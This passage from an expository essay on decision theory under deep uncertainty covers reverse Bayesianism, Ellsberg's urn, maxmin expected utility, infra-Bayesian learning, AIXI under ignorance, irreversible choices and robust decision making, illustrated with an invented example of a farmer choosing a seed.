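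Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule of keeping ratios fixed holds under Karni and Vierø's assumptions but is not a general requirement of rationality. In their setting, a cinema will show a film in French or German, and at first you consider only thrillers and comedies. Suppose you think the two languages equally likely. You then realise that the film could be a drama, give this a probability of 0.4, and remember that this cinema's dramas are always in French. The probability of a French film rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The ratio between French thrillers and German thrillers can stay the same, so this does not contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem. It does count against the broader rule, which some philosophers have adopted, that relative probabilities should never change when awareness grows.

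Later work relaxes the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several priors and uses the one it trusts most. If it trusts this prior only slightly more than another, a discovery may make it switch priors, and the ratios between its probabilities will then change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that the agent must settle how its new set of possibilities relates to the old one before assigning probabilities.

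### Expecting a discovery without knowing what it will be

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after the discovery, but Steele and Stefánsson also consider what an agent should do beforehand. An agent cannot predict what it will become aware of, but it can learn to recognise when it is likely to become aware of something new. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed way to reduce climate change. Even its supporters admit that science cannot yet predict the effects of using it worldwide.

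Steele and Stefánsson accept that an unexpected discovery may change an agent's beliefs radically. But they argue that an expected discovery has fairly predictable effects, which the standard theory can handle with only a modest change. They defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which says that even in such cases, an agent's present beliefs should match the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. For example, if someone expects a discovery to leave them with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.5 that a project will succeed, and considers both equally likely, their probability now should be 0.7.

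A simpler way to allow for the unknown is to add a state called "something else happens". Suppose that in 4 of 20 earlier releases of foreign species, something unforeseen caused an average loss of 50. The conservationist can then give the extra state a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 50. Her expected utility from releasing the moth without a study is 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · (10 − 50) = −1.6, which is the correct figure, although she still doesn't know what might go wrong. She can use the same method to count good surprises as gains and to allow for surprises from doing nothing.

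With such a record, the conservationist does not need a precautionary heuristic, because expected utility already includes the losses from surprises. Grant and Quiggin's approach is more useful when the record is too short for frequencies but long enough to show that bad surprises occur. Nobody has tried solar radiation management on a global scale, so an agent has no close precedents for estimating the chance of a surprise or the size of the loss.

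## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

An agent whose record is too short to support a single probability distribution can represent its ignorance by a set of them. It calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule, maximin expected utility, is less extreme than plain maximin because the agent averages over outcomes before looking for the worst case.

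### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that seem to call for a worst-case rule. In one version, urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the chosen colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single assignment of probabilities can explain these preferences, because black and red would each have to be less than 50 per cent likely in urn B, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

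A set of probabilities can explain the preference for betting on urn A. Suppose someone thinks urn B could contain anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls. A bet on either colour from urn B is then worth $40 at worst, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

The teaching site EconPort describes a version with one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. In a second choice, both bets also pay if the ball is yellow.

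| Bet | Expected payment with no black balls | Expected payment with 60 black balls | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The rule recommends betting on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, which is what many people do. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each choice pay the same if the ball is yellow. Savage made a similar switch in Allais's problem and then corrected himself. Ellsberg argues that many reasonable people do not want to correct their choices here, and that they choose deliberately and follow a definite rule.

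### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from preferences, much as Savage had derived expected utility. In their framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with known chances. Agents can therefore mix two acts, so that in every state they have, say, an even chance of getting the result of one act or the other. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has six axioms:

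- **Ranking.** The agent can rank all acts, as in Savage's theory.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts in the same proportion with an act that gives the same lottery in every state does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** An act whose result is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
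- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The second and fifth axioms are distinctive. The standard independence axiom allows mixing with any act, which rules out a preference for hedging. In urn B, an even mixture of the bets on black and red wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, while each bet alone has a worst-case value of only $40. Standard independence would require the mixture to be exactly as good as either bet. Certainty independence does not, because it covers only mixing with acts that give the same lottery in every state, and such acts cannot hedge against anything.

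Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the maximin rule represents them for some utility function and some convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If the sixth axiom also holds, the agent's choices determine the set uniquely.

The axioms do not determine which set the agent uses. Someone who treats 40 to 60 black balls as possible satisfies them all, as does someone who allows 0 to 100. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The rule then becomes Wald's minimax criterion, and the set is given in the description of the problem.

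### Hypotheses about part of the world

These axioms cover only a single choice. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel extended the approach to learning in a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that the theory addresses cases where the agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start. This usually happens when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner.

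On AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the idea with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and these may be badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd ones.

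The agent has a prior over such sets. To value an act, it finds the act's lowest expected utility within each set and averages these values, weighted by the prior. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis about even bits and 0.1 to the set of all distributions. A correct bet gains 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

| Option | Lowest value if even bits are 0 | Lowest value if anything is possible | Average |
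|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that the next even bit is 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Bet that the next odd bit is 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent bets only on the even bits. Kosoy says that if the real world lies in one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. Like other learning guarantees, this one usually requires an environment without irreversible mistakes.

### An update rule that keeps to the plan

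Kosoy points out that an agent with a set of distributions can abandon its own plan if it learns in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution on the evidence. In the urn with three colours, for example, suppose the agent wins $100 at once if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, it learns only that the ball is not yellow, and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

Beforehand, the best plan is to bet on black, which wins on black or yellow and is worth $66.67 whatever the urn contains. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions every distribution, the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red, although it had planned to bet on black in this situation.

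The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by keeping two further facts about each distribution: how probable it made the observation, and how much the agent would have earned in the cases now ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a constant. A plan with payoff f has the value

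λ · E_μ[f] + b.

After an observation, the agent removes the histories that the observation rules out from μ, without rescaling what is left, and adds their expected payoff to b. It then rescales the whole set together. In the urn, this gives the following values:

| Contents besides the red balls | Added for yellow | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 yellow | $66.67 | $100 | $66.67 |
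| 60 black | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| Lowest value | | $33.33 | $66.67 |

The agent still bets on black. The worst case for that bet is an urn with no black balls, but in such an urn the ball would probably have been yellow and the agent would already have won.

The drawback of this consistency is that the right update depends on payoffs in cases that did not occur. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent would bet on red. Kosoy accepts that the update depends on the agent's utilities and on its plans for other situations. A critic could reply that money the agent can no longer win should not affect its choice. This disagreement is much the same as the one over Newcomb's problem.

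### Learning a model together with an act

Kosoy also objects to the usual approach to such problems, in which decision theorists give the agent a finished model, often a causal diagram, and ask which act is best. Kosoy instead starts with an agent that plays the same game repeatedly and asks what model it could learn and how it would then act. On this view, choosing an act and learning a model are one problem, because a model is useless to an agent that could never learn it.

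In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot directly include the hypothesis that the predictor foresees its choice, but it can use one in which the predictor may make any prediction and a false prediction leads to infinite utility. If the predictor is always right, no observation will contradict this hypothesis. A false prediction can never be the worst case. In the worst case, then, taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

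Kosoy says the infinite utility began as an ad hoc idea. In later work, Kosoy and Appel represent a false prediction by an empty set of distributions, which marks the event as impossible. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the same result follows without a special reward.

The method fails in a version of the problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to take just that box when it sees it full. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and so leaves the box empty, that prediction is never tested. The agent can recover if it sometimes acts at random, or if the box is sometimes full regardless of the prediction. Kosoy finds this repair "a little hacky". One could instead regard such problems as unfair, because the agent is punished for what it would do in a situation that never arises.

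### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on small problems. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

In one adversarial bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay 1 or nothing. An unknown mechanism picks new chances of payment at every step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. In the worst case the chances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps paying more. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1.

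This comparison is not very demanding, because each rival agent was certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. They consider it correct not to switch, because the mechanism might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payments. But a low-regret method such as Exp4 can earn more when arm 1 stays better. Suppose Exp4 chooses among "always arm 1", "always arm 2" and "pick at random". If the mechanism can't predict Exp4's random choices, Exp4's expected regret over 1,000 steps is at most about 123. When arm 1 keeps paying 0.7 and arm 2 keeps paying 0.4, Exp4 therefore earns at least 577 on average, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns 400. Exp4 guarantees only 277 in the worst case, but over 100,000 steps its guarantee rises to about 0.39 per step, close to the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.4.

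The second problem is a stochastic bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the 0.7 arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but has no probability for the world being risky. The comparison is with Bayesian agents that do have such a probability. The greedy ones pull the arm with the highest expected reward, while those using Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

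| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
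| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each pull of that arm then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once and then avoids it. In a safe world, the same caution makes the agent choose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 each time.

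This agent can learn from early results which arm is which because each arm's chance of paying out stays fixed throughout a run. In the adversarial bandit, the set lets the chances take any permitted values at each step, regardless of what happened before, so no result helps predict the next. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore learn whatever stays fixed under its hypotheses.

In the trap example, worst-case choice helps only when the prior is very wrong. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will avoid the trapped arm if it gives a risky world a probability above 4 per cent. The Bayesian agents failed when their prior was 1 per cent and 99 per cent of worlds were risky. Even a prior of 50 per cent would probably have prevented most of the loss.

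Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent and took both boxes when accuracy was below that, which is the best policy. But the agent had the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tested planning, not learning. So far, the program handles only small sets of hypotheses and can't handle problems with sequences of decisions that depend on one another.

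### AIXI under ignorance

Sets of probabilities also offer a new interpretation of AIXI, whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument for this interpretation and propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

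To value an act under such ignorance, they use the Choquet integral. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, taken over all levels b from 0 upwards,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's predictions guarantee for a utility of at least b. Suppose the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, leaving 0.2 missing. A 0 is worth 4 to the agent and a 1 is worth 10. A utility of at least 4 is certain, which contributes 4 · 1 = 4. The levels between 4 and 10 have a guaranteed probability of only 0.3, which contributes 6 · 0.3 = 1.8. The integral is 5.8.

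The result is the same as assigning the missing probability to the worst possible symbol. In this case, choosing by the Choquet integral is therefore the same as applying the maximin rule to the set of all distributions that give each event at least its guaranteed probability.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.5 · 4 + 0.3 · 10 | 5 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.7 · 4 + 0.3 · 10 | 5.8 |
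| Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 | 0.625 · 4 + 0.375 · 10 | 6.25 |

How the missing probability is interpreted can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe act gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a perilous act gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). If the missing probability means death, always choosing the perilous act has value 2/3 and always choosing the safe one has value 1. If it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, so the perilous policy has value 4/3 and is better than the safe one.

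When the lowest possible reward is 0, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and worst-case interpretations give the same value, so the usual version of AIXI already follows a worst-case rule. The values differ when rewards are negative, because death, worth 0, can then look attractive, while the worst continuation never does. For suitable utility functions, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, which is not generally possible for the death interpretation with negative rewards.

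### How cautious, and about what?

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. The maximin rule values each act by the distribution in the set least favourable to it, so a single extreme distribution can determine the choice. For example, suppose the doctor from the section on Carnap, who has seen 14 of 20 patients recover, has the same utilities as before but now uses a set of values for λ and conditions each resulting prior on the record.

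| Values of λ in the set | Chance of recovery | Lowest expected utility of treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.682 to 0.700 | +0.45 | Treat |
| 0 to 10 | 0.633 to 0.700 | −1.00 | Do not treat |
| All, however large | Just above 0.5 to 0.700 | Close to −5 | Do not treat |

The choice of set reverses the decision, just as the choice of λ did. The last set also prevents learning, because even if a million patients in a row had recovered, some λ in it would be large enough to keep the next patient's chance of recovery near 1/2, and the doctor would still refuse to treat.

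The main defence of worst-case choice is its guarantee that, if the true distribution is in the set, the expected result will be at least as good as the figure the agent calculated. A narrower set makes the agent bolder, but the guarantee then covers fewer possibilities. The guarantee is a good reason to be cautious where a loss would be ruinous, and a weaker one where the agent can recover from a few losses and learn from them.

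Infra-Bayesians can also reply that they don't assume the worst about everything, because they have a prior over sets. A hypothesis under which every act is equally bad has no effect on the choice, so the agent ignores disasters it cannot influence. The prior can also give a very pessimistic hypothesis a small weight. Suppose that after seeing the twenty patients, the doctor gives the first set in the table a weight of 0.95 and the last set 0.05. Treating is then worth about 0.95 · 0.45 − 0.05 · 5 = +0.18, so the doctor treats. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is worth about −0.09, and the doctor does not. The doctor no longer has to pick an exact λ between 0 and 2, but the decision still depends on a weight that the theory does not determine.

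## One decision under deep uncertainty, judged by each theory

In this invented example, a farm must choose a seed for the coming season. Its old seed has had 6 good seasons out of 10. A neighbour has grown a new seed for two seasons, both good, but on different soil. A good season is worth 1 and a bad one 0, so the expected utility of planting a seed is its chance of a good season. The uncertainty is deep because nobody knows how much the soil matters or what two seasons might have failed to reveal about the new seed.

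Three of the theories give figures for this choice:

| Theory | Old seed | New seed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's rule, λ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | New |
| Case-based sum, aspiration level 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Old |
| Case-based sum, aspiration level 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.24 | New |
| Worst case, with chances of 0.4 to 0.8 (old) and 0.2 to 0.95 (new) | 0.4 | 0.2 | Old |

### Why the verdicts differ

Carnap's rule favours the new seed for every λ, because the new seed's chance exceeds the old seed's by 8/((10 + λ)(2 + λ)), which is always positive. This verdict depends on treating a season on the neighbour's soil as equal to one on the farm's. If each of the neighbour's seasons counted as only a fraction w of a season, the new seed's chance at λ = 2 would be (2w + 1)/(2w + 2), and the rule would favour the old seed if w were below 0.2. The formula doesn't include w, so the farmer has to supply it.

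The case-based rule accounts for the difference in soil through its similarity weights. The table gives the farm's own seasons a similarity of 1 and the neighbour's a similarity of 0.4. At an aspiration level of 0.5, the old seed scores 6 · 0.5 − 4 · 0.5 = 1.0, and the new seed scores 0.4 · 2 · 0.5 = 0.4. The new seed loses partly because of the soil and partly because the rule sums over past cases and the new seed has only two. Even with a similarity of 1, it would only tie. The rule switches to the new seed when the aspiration level rises above about 0.57. The averaged version of the rule prefers the new seed for any similarity above zero.

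A farmer who chooses by the worst case would plant the old seed, because ten seasons support a narrower range of chances than two seasons on other land. This farmer would choose the new seed only if its lowest chance were above 0.4. An infra-Bayesian farmer could be less cautious by giving some weight to the hypothesis that Carnap's figures are exactly right and the rest to the full ranges. This farmer would plant the new seed if the weight on Carnap's figures were above about 0.55.

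Under Solomonoff's prior, the order of the seasons matters. If the old seed's four bad seasons were the last four, a short program on which that seed has stopped working would gain weight, while Carnap's rule would still give 0.58. The prior also weights the possibility that soil matters by how many extra bits it takes to describe. Suppose only two programs fit the neighbour's record, one on which the new seed always does well and one on which it does well on the neighbour's soil and fails elsewhere. If the second program is 3 bits longer, the new seed's chance of doing well on the farm is 8/9. If both programs are equally short on the reference machine, the chance is 1/2 and the old seed is the better choice.

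The forum proposal for predicting other players does not apply here, because the harvest depends on soil and weather, not on anyone else's choice. It would apply if the price of the crop depended on how many neighbours planted the new seed.

Under the precautionary principle, the choice depends on whether the new seed might bring unforeseen harm, such as a disease that spreads to other crops. If earlier new varieties have caused such surprises and the old seed is secure, the strong form rules out the new seed. If past experience gives no reason to expect a surprise, the farmer maximises expected utility. The modified form also allows a trial with a fallback. Suppose a trial on a sealed plot loses the farmer 0.1 and the new seed then gains 0.17 per season, the difference between Carnap's figures. The expected gain exceeds the greatest loss only if at least two seasons follow the trial, so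 a trial doesn't help a farmer who is planning for one season.

Regret minimisation gives no useful advice for one season either. With two seeds and one season, exponential weights has an expected regret bound of 0.59, while tossing a coin limits expected regret to 0.5. A farm that sows a test strip of each seed every year can see both results, and over 100 seasons the bound falls to 0.06 per season. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues permits any choice in the first season, since it restricts only what happens in the long run. Both approaches recommend a policy of trials, which requires that the farm can reverse its choices.

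### When the choice is irreversible

Now suppose the new seed crosses with the old one and persists in the soil, so a farm that plants it once can never return to the old seed.

Suppose also that the new seed's chance of a good season on this soil is either 0.95 or 0.2, and that the farm can learn which only by planting it. Never planting it loses about 0.37 per season if the chance is 0.95, and planting it at once loses about 0.38 per season if the chance is 0.2. The farm limits its regret most by planting the new seed at once with a probability of about 0.49, which makes its expected regret about 0.19 per season in either case, however many seasons follow.

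In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives the general argument using a version of the earlier choice between two doors. If two environments differ only in which act leads into a permanent trap, any algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to time in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

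Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the agent periodically returns to its starting point. Others compare the agent only with what was still possible from the position it had reached, so a farm's regret stops growing once it is stuck with a bad seed. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for general enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

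Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result for agents that are certain to approach the best performance still available to them in every computable environment. The result assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because some rare opportunity might be better than anything it has found. Any given event will therefore either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated.

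The other guarantees that trials will lead to success fail for the same reason. Gilboa and Schmeidler's optimisation theorems assume the agent can return to any act. The coverage requirement of bounded inductive rationality can force the farm to test a hypothesis such as "plant the new seed and expect 1". The modified precautionary principle relies on a fallback that is no longer available once the seed is in open ground, so only a trial before then can satisfy it.

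Some guarantees do not depend on repetition. If the true chances lie within the farmer's ranges, planting the old seed for ten seasons will yield at least 4 good seasons on average, whether or not the choice is reversible. Carnap's rule still recommends the new seed, with an expected 7.5 good seasons compared with 5.8 for the old. But if the choice is irreversible and the 0.75 estimate is wrong, the farmer cannot correct the mistake, so the case for the new seed depends on the starting assumptions.

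### Waiting and asking for help

The farmer may be able to learn more before committing. Suppose a free trial in a sealed greenhouse takes one season and reveals whether the new seed's chance is 0.95 or 0.2. To match Carnap's average of 0.75, the farmer gives 0.95 a probability of 11/15, or about 0.73.

| Plan for ten seasons | Expected good seasons |
|---|---|
| Keep the old seed | 5.83 |
| Plant the new seed at once | 7.50 |
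| Grow the old seed during the trial, then choose | 8.25 |

The gain of 0.75 over the best immediate commitment is the quasi-option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced this concept in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that it arises when an outcome is uncertain, an act is irreversible and delay brings information. Waiting therefore gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved.

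In this example, waiting is the best plan for any probability of the higher figure between 0 and about 0.91, so the farmer hardly needs the probability of 0.73. Waiting deals with the farmer's ignorance better than any single estimate does, although it depends on a trial that is cheap, safe and informative. The OECD chapter warns that waiting can do permanent damage, as when countries postpone action on global warming.

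According to the chapter, there are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. Bulte and colleagues found that it justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a case closer to the farm's problem, Wesseler suggested that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value. Grant and Quiggin note that Gollier, Jullien and Treich defend the precautionary principle on similar grounds. A complete risk analysis would already include the value of waiting, so this defence amounts to the claim that most risk analyses are incomplete.

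Asking someone who knows better can also restore a guarantee. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor what to do in its present situation and apply the answer to similar situations, though less reliably the less similar they are. They prove that the agent's average regret relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. Their bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which situations vary. Ignoring constants, the bound after 1,000 seasons averages 0.18 per season if one feature matters and 0.56 if five do.

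Kosoy proves a similar result for a limited number of situations and hypotheses. If the adviser never chooses an act that leads into a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best act, the agent can learn to do better than the adviser.

A suitable mentor for the farmer would be an agronomist who knows how the new seed grows on similar soil. The farmer would again have to judge which soils are similar. If nobody has grown the seed on such soil, the farmer has no mentor to ask.

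### How planners search for robust choices

People who plan reservoirs or climate policy face irreversible choices on a much larger scale. *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) identifies three main ideas in their work: using computers to explore many models, making plans that adapt, and helping the people involved in a decision make sense of it together.

Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) examines one such method, Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. The paper's example is a study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two as ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

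Robalino and Lempert built a model of how people and firms decide what energy to use, and used data and theory to limit its parameters to plausible values. Because there were too many combinations to try them all, they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones. They identified the five parameters that mattered most to the decision and varied these across the selected combinations. For every scenario, they calculated each policy's regret relative to the best of the three policies.

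The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and the new technology either became cheaper with scale or let its users learn something. The last step is to search the scenarios left out of the selection for counterexamples. Planners can use any they find to design new policies and repeat the analysis.

Planners can also start from a policy and work backwards to the conditions under which it fails. Helgeson describes an example by Brown and colleagues based on Boston's reservoirs, where the aim was to meet the demand for water in full with a probability of at least 95 per cent in any year. A model showed which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing system miss this target. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be "too dry" or "wet enough", which is much easier than forecasting the climate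 in detail. But "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, so no single figure describes how the system would perform in such a future.

A farmer could ask in the same way which soils and rainfall would make the new seed do worse than the farm can afford. If planting the new seed is reversible, the farmer might then follow an adaptive plan, sowing it on a tenth of the land and deciding in advance which results would lead them to sow more or stop.

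Planners use induction at several points in this process. They use past data to limit the parameters and later results to revise an adaptive plan. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong* describes using machine learning to find patterns in the simulated outcomes. These patterns are evidence about the models and only indirectly about the world. Planners do not use a prior over the scenarios or a general formula for how strongly past cases support a prediction. They rely on the model instead, so a mistake in its structure can affect every scenario.

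### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

Many of these planners recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough in as wide a range of scenarios as possible. Suppose a planner examines an evenly spaced grid of scenarios, using the same ranges for the two seeds as in the worst-case calculation.

| Chance that counts as good enough | Scenarios in which the old seed is good enough | Scenarios in which the new seed is good enough | Choice |
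|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | Old |
| 0.6 | 50% | 47% | Old |
| 0.7 | 25% | 33% | New |

The threshold works much like the aspiration level in case-based decision theory, and raising it reverses the choice here too.

Mogensen and Thorstad find the concern for robustness appealing. A policy that is optimal under one's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. Worst-case rules avoid this, but they ignore how the options perform between the extremes.

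They mainly worry that counting scenarios may bring back the probabilities that planners claim to do without. The percentages in the table give equal intervals equal weight, as a uniform probability distribution would. If the planner sampled the new seed's chances three times as densely above 0.5 as below it, the new seed would be good enough in 82 per cent of scenarios at the 0.5 threshold and would rank first.

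Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for planners who count probability distributions instead of scenarios. If the evidence does not support any one distribution as correct, the distributions are not rival possibilities of which exactly one is true, so a measure of how many distributions an option is acceptable under is not a probability. They consider the objection harder to avoid when planners count scenarios, as is usual, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be true.

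They also ask why a decision maker should look for an option that is good enough in many scenarios rather than one that is best in many. They answer by comparing scenarios or distributions to voters. On the grid, the old seed is best in 53 per cent of scenarios and the new seed in 47 per cent. Suppose the farmer lists early and late sowing of the old seed as separate options, each slightly better in half of the scenarios where the old seed wins. Each then gets about 27 per cent of the votes, and the new seed wins although nothing about the seeds has changed. If each scenario instead counts as a vote for every option that is good enough, splitting an option does no harm.

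This defence works only if "good enough" means a fixed level. Lempert and colleagues usually define it as low regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding one option can change whether another passes. They prefer regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight and add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe. Their argument is persuasive for irreversible choices, where the main aim is often to stay above some minimum. But it does not determine the minimum, and the choice between the two seeds depends on it.

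It is too early to tell from experience whether the rule works, because the method dates from around 2000 and the effects of the policies it supports will take decades to appear. Existing studies mostly examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion, partly because other voting rules that need no threshold might do even better.

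### The theories compared

| Theory | What the agent must have at the start | How experience carries over | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's inductive logic | A list of properties, utilities and λ | Observed frequencies, mixed with starting probabilities | Highest expected utility |
| Solomonoff's prior and AIXI | A reference machine, rewards and unlimited computing power | Programs that fit the record keep their weight, and shorter ones start with more | Highest expected total reward |
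| Predicting other players | A programming language, payoffs and cut-offs | One program covers all players | Best reply to the predicted acts |
| Case-based decision theory | Remembered cases, similarities, utilities and an aspiration level | Results count in proportion to similarity | Highest weighted sum |
| Following the best record | A list of methods and a learning rate | Methods gain weight when they do well | At random, in proportion to weight |
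| Bounded inductive rationality | An ordered list of hypotheses and their allowances | Tests show which hypotheses keep their promises | Recommendation of the highest bidder |
| Precaution under unawareness | A secure option and a memory of past surprises | Past surprises are a reason to expect more | Highest expected utility among the acts not ruled out |
| Worst-case choice | A set of probability distributions and utilities | Evidence updates the whole set | Highest expected utility in the worst case |
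| Robust satisficing | A model, a range of scenarios and a threshold | Data limit the model and its parameters | Good enough in the most scenarios |
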